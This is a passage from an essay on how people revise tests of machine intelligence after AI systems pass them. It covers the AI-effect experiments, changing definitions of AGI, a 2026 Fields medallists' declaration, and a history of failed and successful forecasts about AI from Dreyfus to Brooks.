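Brooks, McCorduck and Turing reported what they had seen around them. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a similar idea in *The AI Effect* (2023), a set of five studies with 5,111 participants. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (2023), the two began discussing the idea when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, because people who talked about the program kept turning to what it could not yet do.

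They first drew up a list of 20 human attributes and sorted it into two halves.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
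| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

As a check on whether other people would sort the list the same way, 200 participants rated how capable humans and AI were of each item. They rated humans higher on all 20 items, slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", an article about advances in AI, and the other half read an article on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees.

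The remaining experiments addressed other explanations. One tested whether the shift comes from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, participants read no article, and a mere mention that AI was advancing produced the same shift.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would mark down the attributes they share with AI, but participants who had just read about AI rated logic and language just as essential to humanity as other participants did. In the cycle that Brooks described, people demote an ability after a machine acquires it, whereas participants in these experiments kept the old abilities at the same level and raised others. The researchers named their finding "the AI effect", but it shows at most half of the older effect of that name. They also asked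 about being human, whereas the older idea is about intelligence.

The experiments also do not rule out an innocent explanation, which is that people's answers about what is "essential to being human" depend on what they compare humans with. Monin told Simmons that people contrasting themselves with animals used to point to language, reason and logic. Those are poor ways to tell humans from machines, and love or humour are better ones, so someone who gives the newer answer need not feel threatened. Similarly, what we call distinctive about Portugal depends on whether we are comparing it with Spain or Japan.

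Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin, in their summary for general readers, say how large the shift was. An experiment like the main one, with about 400 people in each group, will usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A difference of that size would put about 58 percent of the people who read about AI above the average person who read about trees, compared with 50 percent if the article had no effect. So the result could be quite reliable even if the change was small. Participants gave their ratings shortly after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts a week.

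Santoro and Monin also note that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and that people who now use such tools every day may react differently. Parts of the list are now out of date, since chatbots tell jokes and companies sell them on their personalities. Feeling love and having desires are safer choices because they are not tasks, and a person who treats them as the mark of humanity may never have to change it again.

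Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) had earlier reached a similar result independently in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*. They found that the defeat of a human Go champion had threatened people's sense that rationality and refinement are human qualities. In three experiments, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined than others to see qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as something humans do better. In a fourth study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened qualities valued the alternative ones more as part of humanness. Santoro and Monin used different measures, but both teams drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their group by contrast with other groups. Together, the findings make it fairly likely that the shift towards feelings and relationships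 is real, at least among people who have just been prompted to compare humans with machines.

### When changing the test is sound

None of this shows that people are wrong to change a test, because someone with a defensive motive can still have a good argument.

Chess was a bad test of general intelligence. People had trusted it because humans who play well can usually also read a contract, plan a journey and learn a new game, but nobody had any reason to expect the same of a machine. Deep Blue could only play chess. People who stopped treating chess as a mark of general intelligence in 1997 were correcting a mistake.

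Leaked answers are another good reason. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text from the internet, and if a benchmark's questions and answers are in there, a model can score well by recalling them. The way to find out is to write new questions of the same difficulty. If the score collapses, the old score measured memory. (An open mathematical problem is safer in this respect, as nobody has an answer to leak.)

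So a revision may be honest or not, and the revised test looks the same in both cases. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Can the critic state what was wrong with the old test without mentioning that a machine passed it?
2. Would people have accepted that fault before the result? The best evidence is that somebody published it.
3. Has the critic said what would count next, before anyone knows whether machines can do it?
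4. Is the critic now less sure of the conclusion that the test was meant to settle?

People tend to skip the last question, and a small calculation shows why they shouldn't. Suppose Ana is 80 percent sure that today's machines lack general intelligence, and she thinks the test she has picked is equally likely to be good or bad. A machine without general intelligence has a 5 percent chance of passing a good test and a 40 percent chance of passing a bad one. A machine with general intelligence would pass either kind half the time. Out of 100 imagined cases, a machine passes in 28. It lacks general intelligence in 18 of those (2 with a good test and 16 with a bad one) and has it in the other 10.

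Now a machine passes the test. The test was bad in 21 of the 28 cases where this happens, so Ana should raise her estimate that it was bad from 50 to 75 percent. But the machine lacks general intelligence in only 18 of the 28, so her confidence that it lacks this should fall from 80 to 64 percent. She would be moving the goalposts if she made the first adjustment but not the second.

It also matters whether Ana raised the fault beforehand. By the same numbers, if she had been certain all along that the test was bad, a pass would have lowered her confidence only to 76 percent. People like to think they saw the fault early and tend to remember it that way, so an objection published beforehand is better evidence than a recollection.

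In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected to the Turing test by imagining a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table filled in by its programmers. It would pass the test with about as much intelligence as a jukebox. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that, after five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona. A philosopher who cites Block in response is not making up an excuse, since his objection is decades older than the result. But it may not apply to GPT-4.5, which does not work by looking up whole replies.

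A moral version of the test is a harder case. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated moral passages by a language model as better than passages by people. That met a criterion for passing that Allen and colleagues had proposed earlier. The participants could still tell which were which, probably because the model's were too good. Yet the researchers doubted that the model had moral intelligence, pointing out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

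This reason does well on the first two questions. It is about people, psychologists knew about it long before any chatbot, and it would disqualify a human who passed in the same way. It also shows that the criterion was weak from the start, since skilled moral talk never guaranteed moral concern in humans either. But it doesn't offer a test that a machine could pass. If machines are missing compassion, and no behaviour would count as evidence of compassion in a machine, then the researchers' doubt may be correct, but nothing a machine does will change it.

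### The changing definitions of AGI

Sceptics and enthusiasts accuse each other of redefining artificial general intelligence whenever it suits them. The term has had several definitions, so judging these accusations requires knowing when each one was proposed.

In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, replaced the single threshold with levels. They placed that year's chatbots at the lowest level, "Emerging". They held that no system had reached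 the next, "Competent", which requires matching the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks. The same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI had already arrived, because language models can respond on almost any topic people raise in words. Epoch AI's definition, which includes physical work, is among the strictest.

The case for calling the strict definitions a correction is that they are old. People coined the term "artificial general intelligence" to separate general systems from narrow ones like Deep Blue, so withholding it from a chess or translation program is not a change of mind. Gubrud's definition already required a system that could stand in for people nearly anywhere. A critic who points out in 2026 that an AI system cannot look after a patient overnight or repair a boiler is applying a standard written down before modern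 chatbots existed.

The argument for calling these requirements a retreat is that hardly anyone applied them in practice. If a system in 2010 had written essays and computer programs on request and passed law exams, many people would have called it generally intelligent without asking whether it could fix a boiler. That is roughly Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's position. When such systems arrived, critics also asked for reliability, long-term memory, a body or the ability to learn on the job. Each requirement is reasonable, but the order is suspicious, because each became prominent as systems met an earlier one.

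People can also change a test to make it easier to pass. Companies that have promised AGI benefit from a definition they can meet, and investors may prefer one that is easy to measure. In 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. A firm could earn that much with software that does a few things extremely well.

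The computer scientist François Chollet made the clearest attempt to revise a test openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that enough built-in knowledge or training data can make a system skilled at a particular task, so intelligence should mean how efficiently a system learns new skills. He published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy and that were meant to be hard to prepare for by practising other tasks. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC within the permitted budget and 87.5 percent with far more computing. A harder version followed in March 2025.

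This case does rather well on the four questions, although it looks like a pure example of the cycle, with a new test appearing within months of a machine passing the old one. Chollet had already given his reason in 2019. He also gave a stopping rule, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under that rule, replacing the puzzles is the procedure, and the measurement is how hard it becomes to write new ones. Chollet acknowledged o3's result, calling it a surprising and important jump.

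Most disputes about AGI do worse, mainly on the last two questions. "All economically useful work" is a fixed standard, but nobody can give it as an exam, and the exams people can give keep becoming too easy. A sceptic who says law exams never mattered should be able to name a result that would, and should think AGI more likely than they did before machines passed those exams. The dispute over the word mostly doesn't matter for wages, because employers can buy the same systems whether or not people call them AGI.

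### The Fields medallists' declaration

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

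This pattern is familiar. For generations, solving a famous problem was the hardest test in mathematics. Within three days of a machine passing it, leading mathematicians said that solving problems was never really the point of mathematics.

The first evidence that they are right is that their view predates language models, so it did not begin as a defence of the profession against them. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) traces it to a 1994 essay by William Thurston, a Fields medallist, on how mathematicians advance human understanding. Thurston discussed Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were unhappy with it. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand why it was true, which a list of cases did not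 help them do.

De Toffoli and Duede also explain why problem-solving used to be a good proxy. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because no human could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the ideas that make the theorem true. AI can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. Similarly, chess failed as a test of general intelligence because skill at it went with general intelligence in people but not in machines. De Toffoli and Duede add that people can also fall short of the standard, by offering ideas without complete proofs. They cite a 1993 complaint by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that one of Thurston's great insights, published this way, had threatened to become a roadblock.

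Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, makes the proxy more concrete in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* by separating solving puzzles from generating ideas. Outsiders can see that a puzzle was hard and that somebody solved it, so prestige went to solving puzzles. Ideas are much harder to judge, since it can take decades to find out which concepts are worth having. As an example, Goedecke invents a "Goedecke set", the whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime, and asks who cares.

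Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason for the medallists' priority. Cohn thinks outsiders cannot just ask for answers and leave understanding to the specialists, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to ask.

The case that the declaration is a retreat begins with how the profession judges its own members. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But committees judge young mathematicians by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. *Fundamental Mathematics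 in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes nearly the same charge from the other side of the argument. Collas argues that results were only ever what the work left behind, and that the field's economics were wrongly based on treating them as its product long before anyone trained a model.

Mathematicians also agree less about the goal than the declaration suggests. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, places them on a spectrum from those who value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems to those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He made the same point in an essay about 25 years ago, and he objects to telling a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. He sympathises with much of the rest of the declaration. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences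 between successive cubes, then the differences between those. He got nowhere with the theorem, but he discovered a general rule about powers and understood the subject better when he met it later in class. An AI that supplied the proof would have removed his reason to try.

The declaration's timing also raises the question of whether the signers invented its principle after Navier–Stokes. Terence Tao, who posted the declaration on his blog, wrote there that it grew out of discussions among the signers over the preceding week. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. But some of the signers had taken the same position before September. Leiden University (2026) reported that in June Peter Scholze praised the earlier *Leiden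 Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. One of its drafters, the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris, wrote that month that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. His article, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), dates the project to a workshop in September 2025. The signers therefore did not invent the principle after Navier–Stokes, but AI was already making news in mathematics when the Leiden project began, so Thurston is still better evidence that the principle was not a response to AI.

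András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, admits that he fears for his own job, and argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that recent statements often confuse that fear with the aim of research. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in the response that accompanies Doğan's, expects the medallists' objections to age badly because what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He adds that people once offered great rewards for a way to find longitude at sea, and nobody mourns that problem now that satellites solve it.

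The medallists do well on the first two of the four questions. The fault in the proxy is independent of AI, and people accepted that it existed in 1976 and 1994, though many mathematicians and nearly all hiring committees acted as if it didn't. The medallists do badly on the third question, because the declaration gives no way to tell whether a piece of AI mathematics has produced understanding. De Toffoli and Duede come closer, since they ask for a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. But they say in advance that even this would not be enough, because mathematics also includes developing theories, asking new questions, educating people and making beautiful work. Saying so in advance is honest, but it would be more informative if they indicated which of these things they expect AI to be unable to do.

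Whether confidence has dropped depends on the conclusion. The medallists have clearly changed their view of what AI can do, and they expect their profession to have to adapt. If the declaration's only message is that companies should stop using famous problems as advertisements, it is consistent with AI's success and is not a retreat. But the signers also write that without willing mathematicians to develop them, "AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive". That is an absolute claim about what AI cannot do, and they give little argument for it. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain fundamentally limited in other ways.

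The declaration describes a process that could serve as a test. After someone solves a famous problem, a community simplifies the proof through talks and discussion until, ideally, a textbook presents it to graduate or even undergraduate students. If an AI system took the Navier–Stokes proof through those stages with little human help, and students learned as much from its textbook as from one by a good mathematician, the claim that such ideas need mathematicians to bring them alive would have failed. Anyone who responded by naming a further stage would be changing the test after the AI had passed it.

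## Predictions that machines would never do a task

A fair count of failed predictions has to be based on what people wrote and when. Very few of the famous claims are that machines will never do a task. Most are that a task is beyond a certain kind of machine, or beyond machines for now, and people who retell them tend to drop the condition.

### Chess and Go

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He had good evidence, since one much-praised program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. His statement was about the programs of the time, so his reputation for saying that no computer would ever play decent chess is unfair. He did later lose to a chess program.

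He thought this was because a good player notices an interesting part of the board without going through every move, and decides what counts as "danger" only as precisely as the position requires, while a program needs the definition in advance. But whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. So the programmer must settle for either a crude definition or a circular one.

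Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle play chess by calculating the whole game, and he called the difficulty of doing so "only a practical objection". He declared that the attempt to write human judgement into rules was doomed. In 1967 he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts, and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he described himself as a rank amateur. The claim about amateur chess had failed within two years of its publication, but the loss did little damage to his theory. Even Deep Blue's win in 1997 relied mainly on the fast calculation that Dreyfus had allowed for.

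Douglas Hofstadter's forecast is a clearer failure. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. Programs that good "will be programs of general intelligence," he wrote, as temperamental as people, and one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, proved him wrong 18 years later.

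In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to this passage after Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer questions such as "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Kasparov lost the rematch, but people can still occasionally use the same skill. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

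In July 1997, less than three months after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. The New York Times article that quoted him, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), gave good reasons why Go was harder for computers than chess. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves on each turn, and a Go player among about 200. After four moves, there are about 1.5 million possible positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one Go move if it looked as far ahead as Deep Blue did in chess.

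Even if a Go program could have searched far enough ahead, it could not have identified the best of the resulting positions. A chess program can estimate roughly who is winning by adding up the pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns. Go has no such formula, and a single stone can reverse the situation. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. A foundation in Taipei offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer expired in 2000 with nobody close to winning it.

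This was a sound explanation of why Deep Blue's method would fail at Go, but programmers then found other methods. In 2009 a program called Fuego played the professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small board. Its developers explain in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that it was given only the basic rules of Go. It needed no formula to judge a position, because it played a large number of partly random games from there to the end and counted how many it won. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. It beat Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years after Hut suggested it might take a hundred.

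### Tasks with rules that nobody can write down

Dreyfus made a much stronger claim about translation, which he grouped with riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns as "totally intractable" for digital computers. He gave the example of someone betting on a horse, who normally considers its age, jockey and past results. But the decisive fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. He argued that a program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Words raise the same problem, because each one gets its meaning from a context made of other words.

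This claim held for about half a century. US government agencies had spent some $16 million on machine translation by the mid-1960s, with poor results, and the results were not much better over the next decades. Dreyfus thought that real progress would need an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had wondered about a machine that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks are fairly close to what Shannon described, but they run on ordinary digital chips. Google moved its translation service to them in 2016. Dreyfus was right that nobody could write down the rules for translation, but he was wrong to conclude that this ruled out digital computers.

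Four decades after Dreyfus's report, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005) that a computer can replace a person at a task if the information is in a form the computer can use and people can express the processing as rules. The rules can be logical, as in checking a credit card number against a reservation, or statistical, as in using thousands of old mortgages to estimate which new ones will default.

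They thought that some tasks met neither condition. Their best-known example, also in their book of the previous year, is a truck driver turning left against oncoming traffic. Their other examples were writing a convincing legal brief, guiding a stent through an artery near the brain, and solving a problem that no programmer had foreseen. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell". For example, a parent can ride a bicycle but cannot explain it well enough to keep a child from falling off. They wrote of the driver's left turn that "it is unlikely we could determine the rules that describe the processing". They also included the words "at least today", which many later accounts leave out.

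Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the state's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. These vehicles are taxis, not trucks, but they routinely turn left across oncoming traffic. Language models now draft legal briefs too, although some lawyers have filed briefs that cite precedents the model made up.

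Levy and Murnane's examples of statistical rules included neural networks, the method that would prove them wrong. They put neural networks in the middle of their scale, with mortgage scoring and the recognition of spoken names, and put driving further along, among the tasks they thought no rules could handle. Driverless cars rely heavily on much larger networks trained on far more data. Nobody wrote down how to make a turn, because the network could learn it from examples even though no one could explain it.

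### Bets about language and image models

Claims since 2020 are easier to settle, because some of the people who made them agreed on terms in advance. In June 2022 image generators could produce attractive pictures but could not follow detailed instructions. They mixed up the colours and positions when asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me". "AI-complete" means as hard as building human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reprints Vitor's argument that the models did well only on vague requests that left plenty of room for interpretation.

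They bet on five prompts. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, one described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sat on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. A model had ten attempts at each prompt and had to get three of the five right by June 2025.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won, but an independent evaluation found that the pictures were not good enough. Newer models also fell short in January 2024. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 4o finally met the terms. Vitor's prediction had failed within three years, but Alexander's estimate of "a few months" was too short. Forecasters also expected success too early. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022),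 the community estimated a 90 percent chance that a model would win the bet during 2023, and none did.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who was not a party to this bet, responded in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but denied that this settled the general problem of how to understand and build wholes from their parts. His objection to the headline is fair, because five prompts are a small sample and a model could draw a cat in a top hat but still fail on a more complicated scene. Vitor still lost the bet, having agreed that these five prompts would decide it.

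Marcus had a similar argument with a reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten. The reader pointed out that current models perfectly handle the examples Marcus had used to show that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was unreliable. Marcus asked which specific claim was supposed to be wrong. He said his main claim, made in 2022, was that adding training data alone would not stop models from inventing facts and reasoning badly, and that this still seemed true. He has a point, since describing GPT-2's mistakes is not a forecast about its successors. But it is hard to see what could prove his main claim wrong. Developers have done much more than add data. They have also trained models to work through problems in steps, for example, so even a model that never made anything up would not refute him. By late 2026 models reason well enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they still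 invent facts.

Marcus has also accepted a bet that could prove him wrong. According to the same reader, it requires AI to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery by the end of 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 make betting against the discovery look much less safe than it did when they argued about it.

### Why these claims failed

The table lists eight tasks that a named person doubted a machine would do and that a machine later did. The dates in the third column involve some judgement. For translation, a later year than 2016 would also be reasonable.

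| Task, and who doubted it | Reason given | When a machine did it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising distorted patterns (Dreyfus, 1965) | No program can list every relevant fact | 2012 | 47 years |
| Translating a natural language (Dreyfus, 1965) | Each word's meaning depends on the others | 2016 | 51 years |
| Beating anyone at chess without general intelligence (Hofstadter, 1979) | Great chess needs a whole mind | 1997 | 18 years |
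| Beating the best humans at Go (Hut, 1997) | Search is useless with so many moves | 2016 | 19 years |
| Turning left against traffic (Levy and Murnane, 2004) | Nobody can state the rules | 2020 | 16 years |
| Writing a convincing legal brief (Levy and Murnane, 2005) | Nobody can state the rules | 2023 | 18 years |
| Solving a problem nobody foresaw (Levy and Murnane, 2005) | Software handles only what its programmers foresaw | 2026 | 21 years |
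| Drawing detailed scenes to order (Vitor, 2022) | Current models manage only vague requests | 2025 | 3 years |

Most of the reasons given for these predictions concern a particular method, such as search for Go or explicit rules for translating German. They are often correct that the method will fail. The mistake is to treat it as the only one available. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus of this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), saying he concluded that no algorithm could do something because he could not imagine how a particular one would. People are bad at guessing which methods their successors will invent, and forecasters who understand the current method best may be the most inclined to think in its terms.

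Hofstadter reasoned instead from what chess is like for people. Grandmasters seem to use imagination, memory and nerve together, so he assumed that a program would need them too. Vitor had watched a model make mistakes and inferred that the mistakes were deep. That may be the weakest of these reasons, because a model's errors at one time are little evidence of whether more training would remove them. Someone making the same inference in 2026 would at least need to check that the error has persisted across several generations of models.

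### The opposite error

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". He and Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958. They also predicted that, within the same period, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

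None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. A computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. If that result is too minor to count as "important", the mathematics prediction did not come true until the proofs of 2026. Critics have never agreed on when the music prediction came true, and most psychologists still write their theories in words.

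Dreyfus collected these forecasts and noticed that they tend to follow an early success. Simon's group had a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook, and they thought that only moderate extrapolation was needed to reach what they had forecast. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Another scientist praised Gelernter's program for finding a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

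Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, gave the best explanation of the pattern. He said researchers had solved many problems quickly and thought only a few remained, but the ones they had solved were the easiest. Car executives repeated the mistake. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior people in the industry had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) shows that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true.

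Machines did these tasks sooner than the people who said "never" or "a century" predicted, but later than those who said "ten years" predicted. Dreyfus and Simon looked at the same chess programs within a few years of each other, and Dreyfus was much closer on the next decade, while Simon was closer on the next half-century.

### Claims that have held

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently and humans do it badly, but in his view it needs less computation than people suppose.

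Levy and Murnane (2004) write in *The New Division of Labor* that a computer could already play a good game of chess in 1964. It was therefore easy to assume that computers would soon be able to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl of fruit, as a four-year-old can. Forty years later nobody had programmed one to do that. Judging from Dreyfus's survey, their date for chess is a few years too early.

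The paradox has since narrowed. Computers now recognise faces and drive cars, tasks that are largely perception. But Brooks points out that a car has only three things to control: its steering, engine and brakes. A humanoid robot has about 80 joints and has to keep its balance. The paradox still holds for tasks that depend on touch and force, such as supporting an old man's weight as he gets out of bed. In July 2026, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could reliably help an elderly person into bed, wash them or help them use the toilet.

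Brooks's predictions are the best available test of careful pessimism, because he dated them and has scored them in public every year. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions, one on self-driving cars, one on robotics and AI, and one on space travel. For most of the predictions, he gave a "no earlier than" year. He marked anything he did not expect before 2050, when he would be 95, as "not in my lifetime". Many readers thought he was a terrible pessimist, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 percent.

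His worst miss was about driverless taxis. He predicted that no major US city would have a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", and that it had arrived eight years early. He added that this was not what people had expected, since humans still help the cars. Remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't resolve a situation, and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers have left open. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests for human confirmation at once that the replies came late, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

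The objection is true, but it makes the forecast hard to score. Brooks applied a different standard to another of his forecasts, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In July 2026 he decided to count services with remote helpers, which makes that forecast easier to refute. Under the same rule, the 2032 forecast would be wrong by eight years.

He also closed the 2028 forecast early, because he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in 2027. By September, Waymo was in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It would now have to grow about three and a half times to reach 50 by the end of 2027. That still seems unlikely, but less so than when he closed the question.

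His forecasts about robots in homes have held so far. He predicted that no robot would carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door before 2028, and that no robot able to get around almost any US home would be sold, even at a high price, before 2030. In January 2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step.

Brooks's predictions differed from Hofstadter's and Vitor's in three ways. He attached years to his claims and described fairly specific events, so people would notice if he was wrong. He forecast how quickly companies deploy machines, which is a slow process, rather than what intelligence requires. He also kept to subjects he knew. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in pricing it.

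He also gives physical reasons that don't depend on the software. For example, he estimates that the danger from a walking humanoid rises roughly with the cube of its weight. A heavy robot could hurt the person it falls on, and a light one is too weak to hold a person up. Better software might make falls less frequent, but it would not make a light robot stronger.

One of Brooks's newer claims, that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", looks more like Dreyfus's. Part of his argument is that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. Here he is criticizing the current method, which companies could change. Brooks seems aware of this. He limits the claim to ten years, says he is confident about the data, and admits that his further doubt about whether learning is the right approach at all may not hold up.

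Simon also made a successful forecast, much less famous than the chess one. In 1960 he wrote that computers would lead to a larger share of people working in jobs where face-to-face service matters. He said he was confident of that but far less confident about which jobs they would be. Levy and Murnane judged in 2004 that he had been largely right.

### What eight out of eight is worth

People doubted that machines could do the eight tasks in the table, and machines have since done all eight. This might seem to support the pessimistic inference. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to calculate a probability from such a run.

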